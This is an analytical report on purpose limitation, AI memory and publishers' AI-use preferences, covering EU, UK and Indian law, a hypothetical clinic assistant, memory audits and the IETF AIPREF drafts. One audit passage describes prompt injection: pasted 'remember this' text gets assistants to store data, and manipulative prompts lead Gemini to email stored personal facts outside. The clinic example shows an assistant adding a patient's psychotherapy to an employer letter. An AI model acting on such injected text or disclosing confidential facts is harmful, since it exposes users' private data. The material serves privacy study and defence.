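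France's regulator, the CNIL, gave more concrete advice in its 2024 guidance on developing AI systems. If the developer already knows the operational use, that use also defines the purpose of the development. Otherwise, the developer should name both the type of system and the functions it could technically perform. "Developing a generative AI model" is too vague, but developing a large language model that can answer questions, draft letters and code, translate and summarise is acceptable. The CNIL also encourages developers to state the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions they have excluded by design, and the conditions of use.

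The CNIL's approach is a workable compromise, but it allows a less specific purpose than the Working Party did. The description the CNIL accepts would fit nearly every language model on the market, so it rules out very little. It also describes a model at only one point in time. If a developer described its model as a tool for writing and translation, and later connected it to a browser and a payment system, it would have to decide whether this was a new purpose or the same model with better tools. The EDPB calls for case-by-case assessment of whether development and deployment have separate purposes.

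The EDPB draft on web scraping adds little on this point. Its one paragraph on purpose limitation restates the rule and refers readers to Opinion 28/2024. The part on legitimate interests recommends that developers of general-purpose models state the objective of the development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

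The draft covers scraping for training and fine-tuning, but not for retrieval. An assistant that fetches the regional newspaper's report of a trial to answer a question about the defendant also processes personal data. A crawler that fills the assistant's index would fit the draft's definition of web scraping, which is the automated extraction and storage of information from public web services. The draft mentions AI systems that search the web only once, when the EDPB warns that a model connected to a search tool might identify people who meant to write anonymously. So an operator of a retrieval system has the GDPR's general rules but no specific advice on how to apply them. The draft also leaves out organisations' own data, such as the clinic's, although the EDPB adds that data protection law still applies there.

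The draft connects data protection with robots.txt files like the newspaper's. The EDPB advises developers to skip websites that clearly oppose scraping, and it treats such restrictions as evidence of what people can expect. In one example, a person posts on a platform that blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI development on users' data, so she cannot reasonably expect third parties to scrape her posts for that purpose. A missing robots.txt file, however, is not consent. The examples don't settle what people can expect when a site, like the newspaper's, blocks training crawlers but allows those that feed AI answers.

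### Lists in place of a test

The UK kept the open test after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of exceptions. The Act inserted a new Article 8A into the UK's version of the GDPR, with factors much like those of Article 6(4). It also names uses that organisations may treat as compatible without weighing the factors. An annex covers uses including public security, emergencies, detecting crime, safeguarding vulnerable people and collecting tax. Ministers can add to the annex by regulations that Parliament must approve, but only where they consider the processing necessary to protect one of a set of public objectives. Those objectives include important economic interests of the UK, so a minister could at least argue for adding AI training.

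The annex, as enacted, has no entry for AI, so a developer would more likely rely on another part of the Act, which treats scientific research as compatible when the researcher keeps certain safeguards. The Act's definition of research includes commercial work and technological development, if the work can reasonably be described as scientific. The clinic's supplier could claim that fine-tuning is research of this kind. The parties would then argue about whether fine-tuning is "scientific" instead of about the five factors, and that question may be no easier to settle.

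India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 takes the opposite approach, with a closed list of uses that need no consent, including medical emergencies, employment, court orders and state benefits. One entry covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose without objecting to its use, which would probably include looking up a patient's old messages to book her next visit. The Act has no general compatibility test for uses further from the original purpose. For the shared model, the supplier would need fresh consent, anonymised data or a separate exemption, such as the one for research.

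Lists make some answers quicker. The Indian clinic would know almost at once that it needed consent for the shared model, whereas the European clinic might pay for a legal opinion first. But unlike the five factors, a list needs amending when a new technique raises a problem its drafters had not considered, and until then organisations stretch the nearest existing entry to cover it.

### "AI" as a named interest

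The EU is considering a change that would name a technology in the GDPR. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package's changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

The Commission's text contained a new Article 88c, which would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). Organisations would have to document the three-step test and give people an unconditional right to object, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). A companion provision would have allowed special categories of data, such as health data, to appear incidentally in AI training.

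The Commission also proposed to treat reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose without the Article 6(4) assessment. This change would have affected purpose limitation more directly, and much depends on what counts as research. In an April 2026 note to member states, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, suggested a definition based on independence, contribution to the public interest, ethical standards and verifiable results. A supplier improving its own booking product would have trouble meeting that definition.

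In March, Latvia told the Council of the EU that the proposed Article 88c, as a rule for a single technology, could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. Reports of the data protection regulators' joint opinion differ in emphasis. According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the regulators saw no need for the article and wanted clearer safeguards if it stayed, while Agence Europe (2026) reported that they favoured it on condition of safeguards. By mid-April a compromise text had dropped the article, a change Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

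The proposal on legitimate interests and AI returned in the autumn as Article 88bis of a leaked draft under the Irish presidency. ETUCE, a European federation of education unions, attacked the draft on 23 September in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The member states kept the article in the negotiating position they adopted on 21 October. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the wording. Organisations may process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests, subject to the existing balancing test. Safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object apply to AI processing on any legal basis. That right is weaker than the Commission's unconditional one, because an organisation relying on legitimate interests can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds. Health data and other special categories may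 be present only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. Germany reportedly complained about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence of its view of the AI article.

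The governments' case for the package is mainly economic. In the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, the presidency promised businesses quick simplification with protections intact. The AI article had already been removed by then, and Denmark had complained, in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without it. Another argument is that Article 88bis would provide legal certainty by writing down what regulators already allow. Cornelißen notes that AI companies already rely on legitimate interests for training and that the practice has been legally contested. Under the EDPB's own draft, a developer will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only text people have manifestly made public, respects copyright opt-outs and limits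 memorisation.

The privacy organisation noyb, led by Max Schrems, strongly disagrees and calls the change a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that companies could use nearly all the personal data they have gathered over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, as long as they did so "in the context of AI". It also argues that the safeguards in the text add nothing, because the GDPR already requires them of every organisation.

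noyb seems right about the safeguards, or nearly so. Its claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful is harder to square with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test survives. A company would still have to show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. But the article would largely settle the first of the EDPB's three conditions in advance, and a company could cite it on the third as proof that legislators value AI development highly. How far courts would let that tip the balance is anyone's guess.

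Article 88bis supplies a legal basis but formally leaves purpose limitation unchanged, because the compatibility test is a separate requirement. A social network that collected posts so that friends could read them would still have to work through the five factors before training AI on them. The network might argue that the new article is one of the laws that Article 6(4) exempts from the test. That argument looks weak, because the exemption is meant for laws that protect public objectives, whereas the article would rest on the company's own interests.

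The practical effect on purposes could be larger. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB gave examples of legitimate interests that specify what the AI is for, such as a conversational agent that assists users, a system that detects fraud, and better detection of security threats. "Developing and operating AI" describes only the technique, and would cover all three examples as well as targeted advertising. If a company gave it as the purpose in a privacy notice, a regulator ought to reject it as no more specific than "future research", but that becomes awkward when the legislators have used nearly the same words.

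The word "operating" also matters because it extends the article from training to everyday use. Ten years ago, a clinic's spam filter or a shop's product recommendations would have been ordinary software. More ordinary software now contains a model, so the category would keep growing without any change to its wording, which is the kind of drift Latvia anticipated in its objection. A company might even add a model to a process to qualify.

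The clinic would gain little from Article 88bis, because its messages are full of health details that are clearly not incidental. Companies that scrape the web would gain more. On a common reading, a scraper collects the data afresh for its own purpose, so it has no earlier purpose to be compatible with, and its main obstacle is establishing a legal basis. Someone who commented on a newspaper article in 2009 would then be protected almost entirely by the balancing test and the right to object.

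The European Parliament can still change or remove the article. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members on privacy. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had no position when the governments agreed theirs. It expects to adopt one in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only then, so the EU will miss its leaders' target of agreeing all such packages by the end of 2026.

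## What purpose does an agent's memory serve?

The GDPR's compatibility test works when someone at an organisation decides to use old data for a new purpose and compares that purpose with the original one. An assistant with memory can reuse an old fact mid-conversation, often without anyone making a decision that would prompt the comparison.

### From a conversation to a stored note

Language models have no memory of their own. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, explains that developers have to add it as a separate component. The regulator cautions readers about the word "learning", because an agent adapts to its user by storing information, without retraining the model.

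Suppose a patient writes to her clinic's assistant in March to book a physiotherapy appointment. She can't come on a Tuesday morning because she sees a psychotherapist then, so the assistant books a Wednesday. When the chat ends, the software runs the model again on the transcript, with an instruction to list anything worth remembering. The model returns "Not free on Tuesday mornings (weekly psychotherapy)", and the software saves that line with the date and her patient number. The patient never asked for this, which seems typical. *ForgetMeNot* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of commercial assistants, cites earlier research on ChatGPT in which users had not initiated 96% of stored memories.

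The simplest memory store is a list of dated notes in a file or database. A profile has fixed fields, such as "usual free times", and the software overwrites a field when the information changes. A vector index keeps each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The software can load a short profile into every conversation, but it has to select from a long list of notes. Typically it computes an embedding for the new request, compares it with the embedding of each note about that patient, and takes the closest few. With embeddings of length one, the usual measure of similarity is

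```
similarity(q, m) = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …
```

where q stands for the request and m for a note. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. If the request is (0.6, 0.8) and the note about Tuesdays is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A note that she prefers text messages, at (1, 0), scores only 0.6. The software then places the winning note in the model's context, next to the request and the clinic's standing instructions.

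The AEPD distinguishes three kinds of long-term memory by their content. Semantic memory holds facts, like the note about Tuesdays. Episodic memory holds past events that the agent can use as examples, such as how it handled an earlier complaint. Procedural memory holds rules for doing the work, which some agents revise themselves. The last two can let one patient's case affect the treatment of another. The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that stores old complaints to answer later ones better, and asks whether the agent needs past customers' personal data for that at all.

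### A booking note in a letter

In June the patient asks the assistant for a letter to her employer confirming that she attended the clinic on the afternoon of Tuesday 2 June. The software searches her notes and adds the one from March to the model's context, because the note and the request are both about appointments and Tuesdays. The model drafts a letter that confirms the visit, then adds a sentence saying that she is also away every Tuesday morning for psychotherapy. A receptionist who reads the draft will probably delete that sentence, but if the assistant sends its own emails, the employer will read it.

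Rules about training don't apply, because the model's parameters haven't changed since March. Rules about collection don't apply either, because the clinic had already obtained the fact properly. The similarity formula compares topics and doesn't account for why the patient mentioned her therapy. Of the routes compared earlier, a note most resembles retrieval, whose effects look mild because the text reaches only the conversations that load it and the clinic can delete it. But the harm in this case comes from a single reader seeing one sentence.

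### How "providing the service" came to cover everything

The clinic's contract lets the supplier process messages "solely to provide the service". When the clinic signed it, the service was a booking calendar, and using a message for anything except a booking would have looked odd. The supplier has since turned the product into an assistant that remembers patients. Remembering is now part of the service, so the permitted purpose has drifted to cover every use of a stored note.

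The clause still has some force, since it would be hard to argue that selling the notes to an insurer provides the service. But it cannot distinguish between the assistant's own uses of a note, because offering the patient a Wednesday appointment and telling her employer about her therapy are both things the assistant does for her. The clinic's own purpose, "arranging appointments", is narrower, though a letter confirming an appointment arguably falls within it too.

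There is a good case for reading the clause generously. Patients dislike repeating themselves, and those with the most to explain suffer most when a clinic forgets. A deaf patient should have to say only once that she cannot take phone calls, and someone who needs an interpreter or a wheelchair-accessible room should not have to tell the assistant each time. Good receptionists remember such things, and the AEPD itself calls memory one of the great advantages of these systems.

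It is harder to say how much memory users want. Most of the assistants that Jarin and colleagues studied have it switched on by default, so its wide use is weak evidence of demand. They accept that some people share personal details deliberately to get better answers, but leave that question to a separate study. The deaf patient does want the clinic to remember her deafness so that it will write instead of calling, which is a reason to keep the note but doesn't justify every later use of it.

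### What the regulators recommend

The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data and says that using one "is not a purpose in itself". It suggests imagining that an office assistant or an outside agency did the same task, and gives the example of an agent that books an employee's business trip. The questions about purpose and necessary data are the same whoever makes the booking. By the same comparison, a clinic secretary who told a patient's employer about the patient's psychotherapy would plainly have broken a confidence.

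The AEPD mainly recommends separating an agent's memory. It distinguishes information relevant to the whole organisation, to one processing activity, to one case and to one user. A designer can keep all of it in a single store and rely on the agent to pick out what it needs, divide the store by activity, case and user, or choose something in between. The AEPD does not prescribe one arrangement, but it lists the lack of any separation as a threat, because data from one activity can then enter another or reach third parties involved in it. For example, if a user supplies a password for one purpose, the agent should not be able to find it when another task requires a login. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes the risk as "purpose drift".

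The AEPD also recommends strict retention periods, regular removal of outdated entries, and a way to switch off persistent storage, if necessary only for risky subtasks. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling the model to ignore stored entries. An instruction leaves the entries in place, and the model may not follow it.

Separate stores would have prevented the letter if the clinic treated bookings and correspondence as different activities. If it had filed attendance letters under "appointments", the software would still have found the note. A separated memory is therefore a purpose category that software enforces. This improves on a contract clause, but someone still has to draw the boundaries in the right places.

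An agent's activity logs are a second memory, which the AEPD treats as both a safeguard and a danger. Logs let an organisation trace what went wrong. But when one model serves several activities, its log gathers people's details from all of them, and someone may later reuse it, for example to adjust a model. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report of a workshop with 30 experts, describes the same conflict. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake needs an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients.

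The UK's ICO published its own report on agents in January 2026, though it is not formal guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The report's executive summary does not single out memory, but it describes a problem similar to the clinic's. The ICO lists as a new risk that organisations may set purposes "too broadly" to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. It also mentions the concentration of personal information in personal assistants, and cites systems with "no clear purposes" as an example of poor implementation. Its answer is mostly about design, since it found that the choice of data and tools affects how the law applies.

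Turkey's regulator, the KVKK, also issued a document on agentic AI, dated February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Turkey's Data Protection Authority Warns of Privacy Risks in Emerging Agentic AI*). Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* dates its publication to 12 March and lists purpose limitation among the principal risks. *Personal Data Protection Authority Publishes the Document Titled "Agentic AI"*, a summary by the Turkish law firm Erdem & Erdem, describes the concern that agents collect data from many sources and process it through many stages. The KVKK recommends human oversight and privacy by design. Oversight would have caught the letter if a receptionist had read it carefully, but the AEPD warns that people tend to trust automated output too readily.

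### What assistants store and what users can see

All of these recommendations depend on someone knowing what the memory contains. Jarin and colleagues tested this on the free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes ranging from diet to criminal record, and chose unusual values so that a correct answer would probably come from the account and not from the model's general knowledge. They then held ordinary conversations as these people, mentioning the attributes while asking for help with something else and never asking the assistant to remember anything.

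Next they deleted the chat history, left the saved memory in place and checked that memory in three ways. They looked at the memory page that the assistant shows its users, asked the assistant general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked it about each attribute separately. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
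|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

On average, the memory page showed about half as many attributes as the assistants revealed when asked specific questions, a gap of 21 percentage points. Claude had no gap, while Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on the page but still answered about a third of the questions correctly. Direct questions were not always reliable either. In one exchange, Copilot said it did not have a user's date of birth, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt. A patient who asked such an assistant what it knew about her could get an incomplete answer.

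The gap may have explanations other than a hidden store. A few attributes, such as gender, are easy to guess, and some answers may have come from chats that the deletion had missed. The auditors also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked the specific questions again. The figures below give the share of all answers that revealed the right value, whereas the table counts an attribute if the assistant revealed it at least once. ChatGPT's rate fell only from 35.0% to 26.7% and Copilot's from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%. In a second round of tests, Copilot's deletion worked far better, leaving a rate of 1.9%. These figures are rough because the tests used only two invented people, but they cast doubt on the assumption that deleting a note removes the fact.

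That second round used text that a user might paste from an email or document, with phrases such as "remember this" in it. The user wanted only a summary or a rewrite. The share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. The clinic's patients often forward emails, and the assistant could mistake a sentence in one for an instruction to save something.

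The auditors also tested a case close to the letter to the employer. Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send emails by itself. Using prompts meant to draw out the stored facts, the auditors got it to send 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once, including immigration status and a history of heavy drinking. It mostly withheld identifiers, a category that includes phone and passport numbers, but it did send the user's full legal name and work email address. This shows that an assistant can reveal stored facts by email, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in normal use.

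### Facts in the wrong setting

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more directly in *CIMemories*, a benchmark that tests whether models reveal remembered facts where they don't belong. Each invented user has more than 100 attributes in memory and a range of tasks, such as writing to a particular recipient. An attribute that one task requires is inappropriate for another, so a model can't do well by always sharing a fact or always withholding it.

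The worst model tested revealed up to 69% of the attributes in a setting where they were inappropriate. GPT-5, a 2025 model, revealed only 0.1% on a single task, but the figure rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Different runs revealed different facts. Telling the models to protect privacy made them more likely to share everything or nothing. Newer models may be better at this. The accumulation is more worrying for a clinic, because an assistant that rarely makes a mistake in one letter will write thousands of letters.

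### Privacy as appropriate flow

CIMemories takes its idea of "inappropriate" from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, and secrecy is only one case of this. People tell doctors things they would hide from their employers, and they lose no privacy as long as the doctor uses and shares the information only as those norms allow.

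Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The table applies these parameters to the patient's note. In the third case, she asks one of the clinic's doctors for sleeping pills at a later appointment.

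| Parameter | Rebooking | Letter to employer | Sleeping pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The clinic, through its assistant | The clinic, through its assistant | The clinic, through its assistant |
| Recipient | A receptionist | Her employer | The doctor |
| Type of information | Weekly psychotherapy | Weekly psychotherapy | Weekly psychotherapy |
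| Transmission principle | In confidence, to find a suitable time | Her request to confirm one visit | In confidence, for treatment |
| Result | Appropriate | Violation | Open to dispute |

The purpose "providing the service" allows all three uses. Contextual integrity rules out the letter, because the recipient is outside the clinic and the patient agreed only to the confirmation of one visit. It also suggests that in the first case the assistant could pass on a less revealing type of information, since the receptionist needs to know that Tuesday mornings are impossible but not why. The theory copes well with new techniques because its result would be the same whether the fact came from an adapter, a search index or a receptionist's memory. The GDPR's compatibility test can reach similar conclusions, since it considers context and consequences, but it does not list the recipient as a separate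 factor.

The sleeping pills are a harder case. A doctor might well prescribe differently on learning that the patient is in therapy, and clinics routinely share information among the staff treating someone. But the patient mentioned her therapy to explain a scheduling problem, and may have chosen not to tell this doctor. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then asks whether the new flow of information serves people's interests and the aims of the setting, in this case good care. Sensible people could apply that test and disagree, as lawyers do over the GDPR's factors.

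It can also be unclear which norms are established. Patients have settled expectations of receptionists, but some may treat a chat window like a receptionist and others like a form that goes on file. It can also be unclear whether the supplier whose servers hold the note counts as a recipient. The theory offers less guidance on a note that nobody reads, because it is used to judge flows of information. A patient who doesn't want the clinic's assistant to keep a record of her therapy has to rely on retention limits and deletion.

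## What happened when engineers tried to write a shared vocabulary of AI uses?

The clinic can phone its supplier to ask what "providing the service" includes, but the regional newspaper can't ask every company that crawls its site. Its permissions have to use words that those companies and their software already understand in the same way. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up the AIPREF working group in January 2025 to define those words and aimed to finish by September of that year. Nearly two years later, the group is still arguing about what they mean.

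The definitions carry some legal weight. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, traces the work partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories to the code commit to following the machine-readable preferences that sites express. If a company and a publisher understand "training" differently, they may disagree about whether the company has kept that commitment.

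### Seven drafts in fourteen months

The vocabulary's editors are Paul Keller of Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The table starts with version 02, which Keller and Thomson published in July 2025 as *AI Preference Vocabulary*. The row for version 04 is based on the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025).

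| Version | Training | Other use by AI systems | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02, July 2025 | "training machine learning models or artificial intelligence", with a narrower category for generative models | Using a work as "input to a trained AI/ML model" | An application that "directs users to the location" of the work |
| 03, September 2025 | As in version 02 | None | As before, whatever other preferences the publisher states; summaries excluded |
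| 04, October 2025 | "to train or fine-tune a foundation model" | Generating "outputs that are presented to clients of that system" | Such outputs, if they link to the source and use only verbatim excerpts |
| 05, December 2025 | As in version 04 | None | A search application that gives a link and only verbatim excerpts |
| 06, April 2026 | "production or refinement of an AI model that can generate content" | None | An application whose main purpose is to select works and direct users to them; summaries excluded |
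| 07, August 2026 | "modify the learned parameters" of a model used to generate content | None | As in version 06 |
| 08, September 2026 | "modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | "input to a generative AI model", unless the user directly provides the work | Much as in version 07, but overrides the other two categories |

Versions 02 and 03 also had a catch-all category, Automated Processing, which contained all the others. Since version 06, Keller and Thomson have opened each draft with a note that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

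### Why "search yes, training no" failed

The early drafts relied on the standard distinction between training a model and using it. Their categories were nested, so a preference about a broad category applied to everything inside it unless the publisher stated a different preference for a narrower one. A publisher could write "train-ai=y, train-genai=n" to allow training a model that recognises spam but refuse training for one that writes articles.

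The group invited final comments on version 03 in September 2025, and several participants objected to the whole approach. In its account, the IETF stresses the objection that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, telling developers not to use AI on an article would be like telling them not to use the Python programming language on it. Latvia made a similar objection when the European Commission proposed to name AI in the GDPR. The objection matters most for search engines, which use AI at many points between fetching a page and listing it.

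The group concluded that publishers should state preferences about what the tools are for. In the IETF's account, training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, is a purpose in its own right. That is debatable, because companies train models to use them for something else. The better defence is that training produces a new model that its owner can later use for almost anything, so a publisher may reasonably care about training whatever the developer currently plans.

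The search problem became pressing in October 2025, when the group met in Zürich. Suppose the newspaper had published "train-ai=n, search=y" under version 03. When someone searches for "pool opening times", a search engine ranks the newspaper's article about the swimming pool against other pages, partly using models that have learned from the pages in its index. Version 03 counted that learning as AI training, because the category covered every kind of machine learning model. The newspaper would have allowed the engine to list its articles while refusing one of the steps involved in listing them.

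Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* reports that a representative of one search provider confirmed the difficulty. Conventional search, as it runs today, relies heavily on training on the indexed content. An engine could have followed the newspaper's line literally by leaving the articles out of its training data, but then it couldn't have promised to rank them properly.

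A sentence in version 03 might have saved the line. It applied search preferences to the parts of an application that provide search, regardless of the publisher's other preferences. But a training job that runs overnight on other machines is not obviously a "part" of the application that directs readers to the pool article, and the group did not rely on reading the sentence to cover such a job.

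Site owners had to take the search companies' claim largely on trust, because the companies keep their ranking methods secret, partly to prevent manipulation of the results. A company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot also gains from a broad permission to train. The claim is still believable, because search engines used machine-learned ranking long before ChatGPT.

### Naming the output instead of the method

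The group believed that most content owners wanted to appear in search results but refuse many other uses of their content by finished AI systems. The owners' main worry was substitution, since a reader who gets the pool's reopening date from a summary has no reason to visit the newspaper's site or see its advertisements. Participants from companies that both develop AI and run search engines proposed defining categories by what a system displays. Microsoft's version built on the controls that search engines already offer over how a page appears in their results.

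A small group worked on the idea during the meeting. Its first proposal kept the training categories and added two based on output. This had the same problem, because a search engine with permission to display the newspaper's headline still had no permission to train its ranking model. The second proposal made each output category include the training needed to produce that output. This led to the three categories in version 04: Foundation Model Production, AI Output and Search.

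The output categories work well as techniques change. A company that wants its assistant to give the pool's reopening date can retrieve the article, train an adapter on it or compress it into a trained cache. Version 02 sorted these methods by whether they involve training. Version 04 puts them all under AI Output, because in each case the assistant uses the article to answer a reader. A method invented next year for the same purpose would fall there too, so the publisher only has to decide whether readers may get such answers.

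The group struggled to name the category for links and excerpts. In Zürich, the participants used the placeholder "Lederhosen". Some preferred a name that described the output objectively. Others wanted "search" because publishers would find it easier to use, but critics replied that the word created a false sense of certainty, since people mean very different things by it. At the IETF's next full meeting, in November, the *AIPREF Vocabulary Status Update* slides used the label "Exact Text Match", but the drafts kept "search".

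The word "production" also caused confusion. On the group's mailing list, Farzaneh Badiei (2025) took it to mean a stage after training, which would have made Foundation Model Production broader than the categories it replaced. Another participant replied that the definition covered only training and fine-tuning. Since even people on the mailing list disagreed about a label, an editor who sees only "train-ai" in a help page will probably rely on its everyday meaning.

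Cloudflare had meanwhile gone ahead with its own draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), which has categories for search, for feeding content into AI models when they answer, and for training. Open Future noted that the Zürich categories broadly matched Cloudflare's and took the match as a sign that the categories might fit what website owners want to control. However, Cloudflare's middle category is defined by what goes into a model and the Zürich group's by what comes out, so the two give different results when a model reads an article only to decide which links to show.

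### What the new categories left open

Some participants wanted to let publishers refuse everything at once. In version 03 the newspaper could have written "bots=n, search=y" to refuse all automated processing except search. The nesting rule would have extended that refusal to any technique invented later. This is the simplest remedy for gaps proposed in the group.

An editor can reasonably want no software to process the articles, so critics who called a blanket refusal too broad had a weak objection to what is only a preference. Developers can argue more convincingly that a refusal written today also blocks uses nobody has thought of yet, including good ones. If many sites had published one in 2015, developers would have had less text for the first large language models. Publishers can answer that the refusal would have given them something to bargain with.

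A blanket refusal would also apply to captions for deaf viewers, web archives and software that detects abuse. In version 03, Keller and Thomson responded by listing those who might justifiably ignore a preference, including organisations that make accessible formats and institutions that support research. By version 07 they had left the question of when to follow a preference out of the specification. The drafts have had no catch-all category since version 05. For a time they also barred anyone from adding a category that contained existing ones, which would have permanently ruled out restoring the catch-all. Version 07 dropped that bar, so a later extension could bring it back if it defined how the overlapping categories interact.

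Adapters raised a different problem, because the phrase "train or fine-tune a foundation model" does not specify whether the finished product must itself be a foundation model. If it must, a version specialised for answering questions about local leisure centres might fall outside the category. One argument for including fine-tuned models is that they keep most of the original model's abilities. Another is that excluding them would let a company train its model on articles whose owners had refused permission, in a short final round, and call the result specialised.

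Low-rank adapters are harder still, since they leave the foundation model's parameters unchanged. The newspaper has good reason to want them covered, because an adapter can carry its facts to many readers. A developer who makes one adapter per article and deletes it on request can fairly reply that this is closer to keeping a search index. The group has not settled the matter.

Output categories also depend on a company being able to keep internal processing separate from what users see. That is manageable for a list of links, where one program ranks the pages and another prints their titles, but in a chatbot the stages pass information to each other. Suppose one model infers from the newspaper's article that the pool is closed until 12 May and sends a second model an instruction to recommend the lake. The second model writes "You could swim in the lake" without receiving the article. A developer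 might say that the article stayed inside the system, and the newspaper could reply that its reporting produced the answer.

A narrower rule avoids the argument by allowing internal processing only when the publisher has allowed at least one kind of output. Site owners could then refuse more clearly. Developers wanted to process content internally without asking, as long as nothing reached the user, and they would lose that freedom.

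Because necessary training is permitted, a search engine may end up with a model trained on articles whose publishers allowed search and refused everything else. A company can confine such a model to its own closed service, but a developer who publishes models for download cannot control how others use them. In version 08, Keller and Thomson include a section under which developers would pass on the preferences attached to the training data along with the model, but the group has not decided whether to keep the section.

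The participants also disagreed about whether an output counts if only a machine reads it. The text drafted in Zürich included outputs presented to "automated clients", and Open Future records that the small group was divided on those words and that the full group had the same argument. If only human readers count, a company could supply the newspaper's facts to other companies' assistants and claim that it had presented nothing to anybody, which a site owner would want to prevent. But counting every machine would make each exchange between two programs an output, and a single service may consist of dozens of programs run by several companies. Developers can't settle this by checking whether a person is at the other end, because software agents increasingly browse on people's behalf.

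### The return to training, use and search

By December 2025, the AI Output category was gone. Keller and Thomson kept only Foundation Model Production and Search in version 05, and the search category explicitly allowed any training that search needed. An editor could now refuse foundation model production and allow search without contradiction. But the vocabulary had no category for AI-written answers, the use that many publishers worried about most.

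In April 2026, Keller and Thomson replaced "foundation model" with any AI model that can generate content. They also relaxed the rule about verbatim excerpts to let search engines translate a headline or read it aloud. In August, they redefined training as modifying a model's learned parameters and abandoned nested categories. AI Use, last included in version 02, returned in September.

Version 08 handles search better than version 02 did because its definition of a generative model excludes models used for classification, ranking or scoring, even when they write out reasons for their scores. When a use falls under both search and another category, the search preference applies. A search engine can therefore follow "train-ai=n, search=y" without harming the newspaper's ranking, which solves the problem that broke version 03.

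The drafters state that their categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and avoid the internal details of systems. Search fits this description reasonably well, since anyone can see whether a results page links to its source. Training and AI Use do not, because nobody outside a company can observe whether it modified its model's learned parameters or put an article into the model's context. The drafters still state the principle of naming outcomes, but their wording has gone back to naming techniques.

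Cooper reports that the group has made progress on defining training and, after more heated discussion, has mostly agreed on a provisional definition of search. The category now called AI Use is still contentious. The group has tried at various times to make it cover "inference", "grounding" and similar uses.

### The newspaper's line under version 08

Keller and Thomson's vocabulary defines the labels, and a companion draft, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), adds a "Content-Usage" line to robots.txt to carry them. The newspaper's file might then contain:

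```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

A search company may train a ranking model on the newspaper's articles. The newspaper's refusal of training does not apply to a model that only ranks pages, and its permission for search covers such a model anyway. The company could not train on the articles if it used one large model both to rank pages and to write summaries, because that model generates content for users and the search permission covers only models used exclusively for search. It would have to leave the newspaper out of the training data or keep a separate model for ranking.

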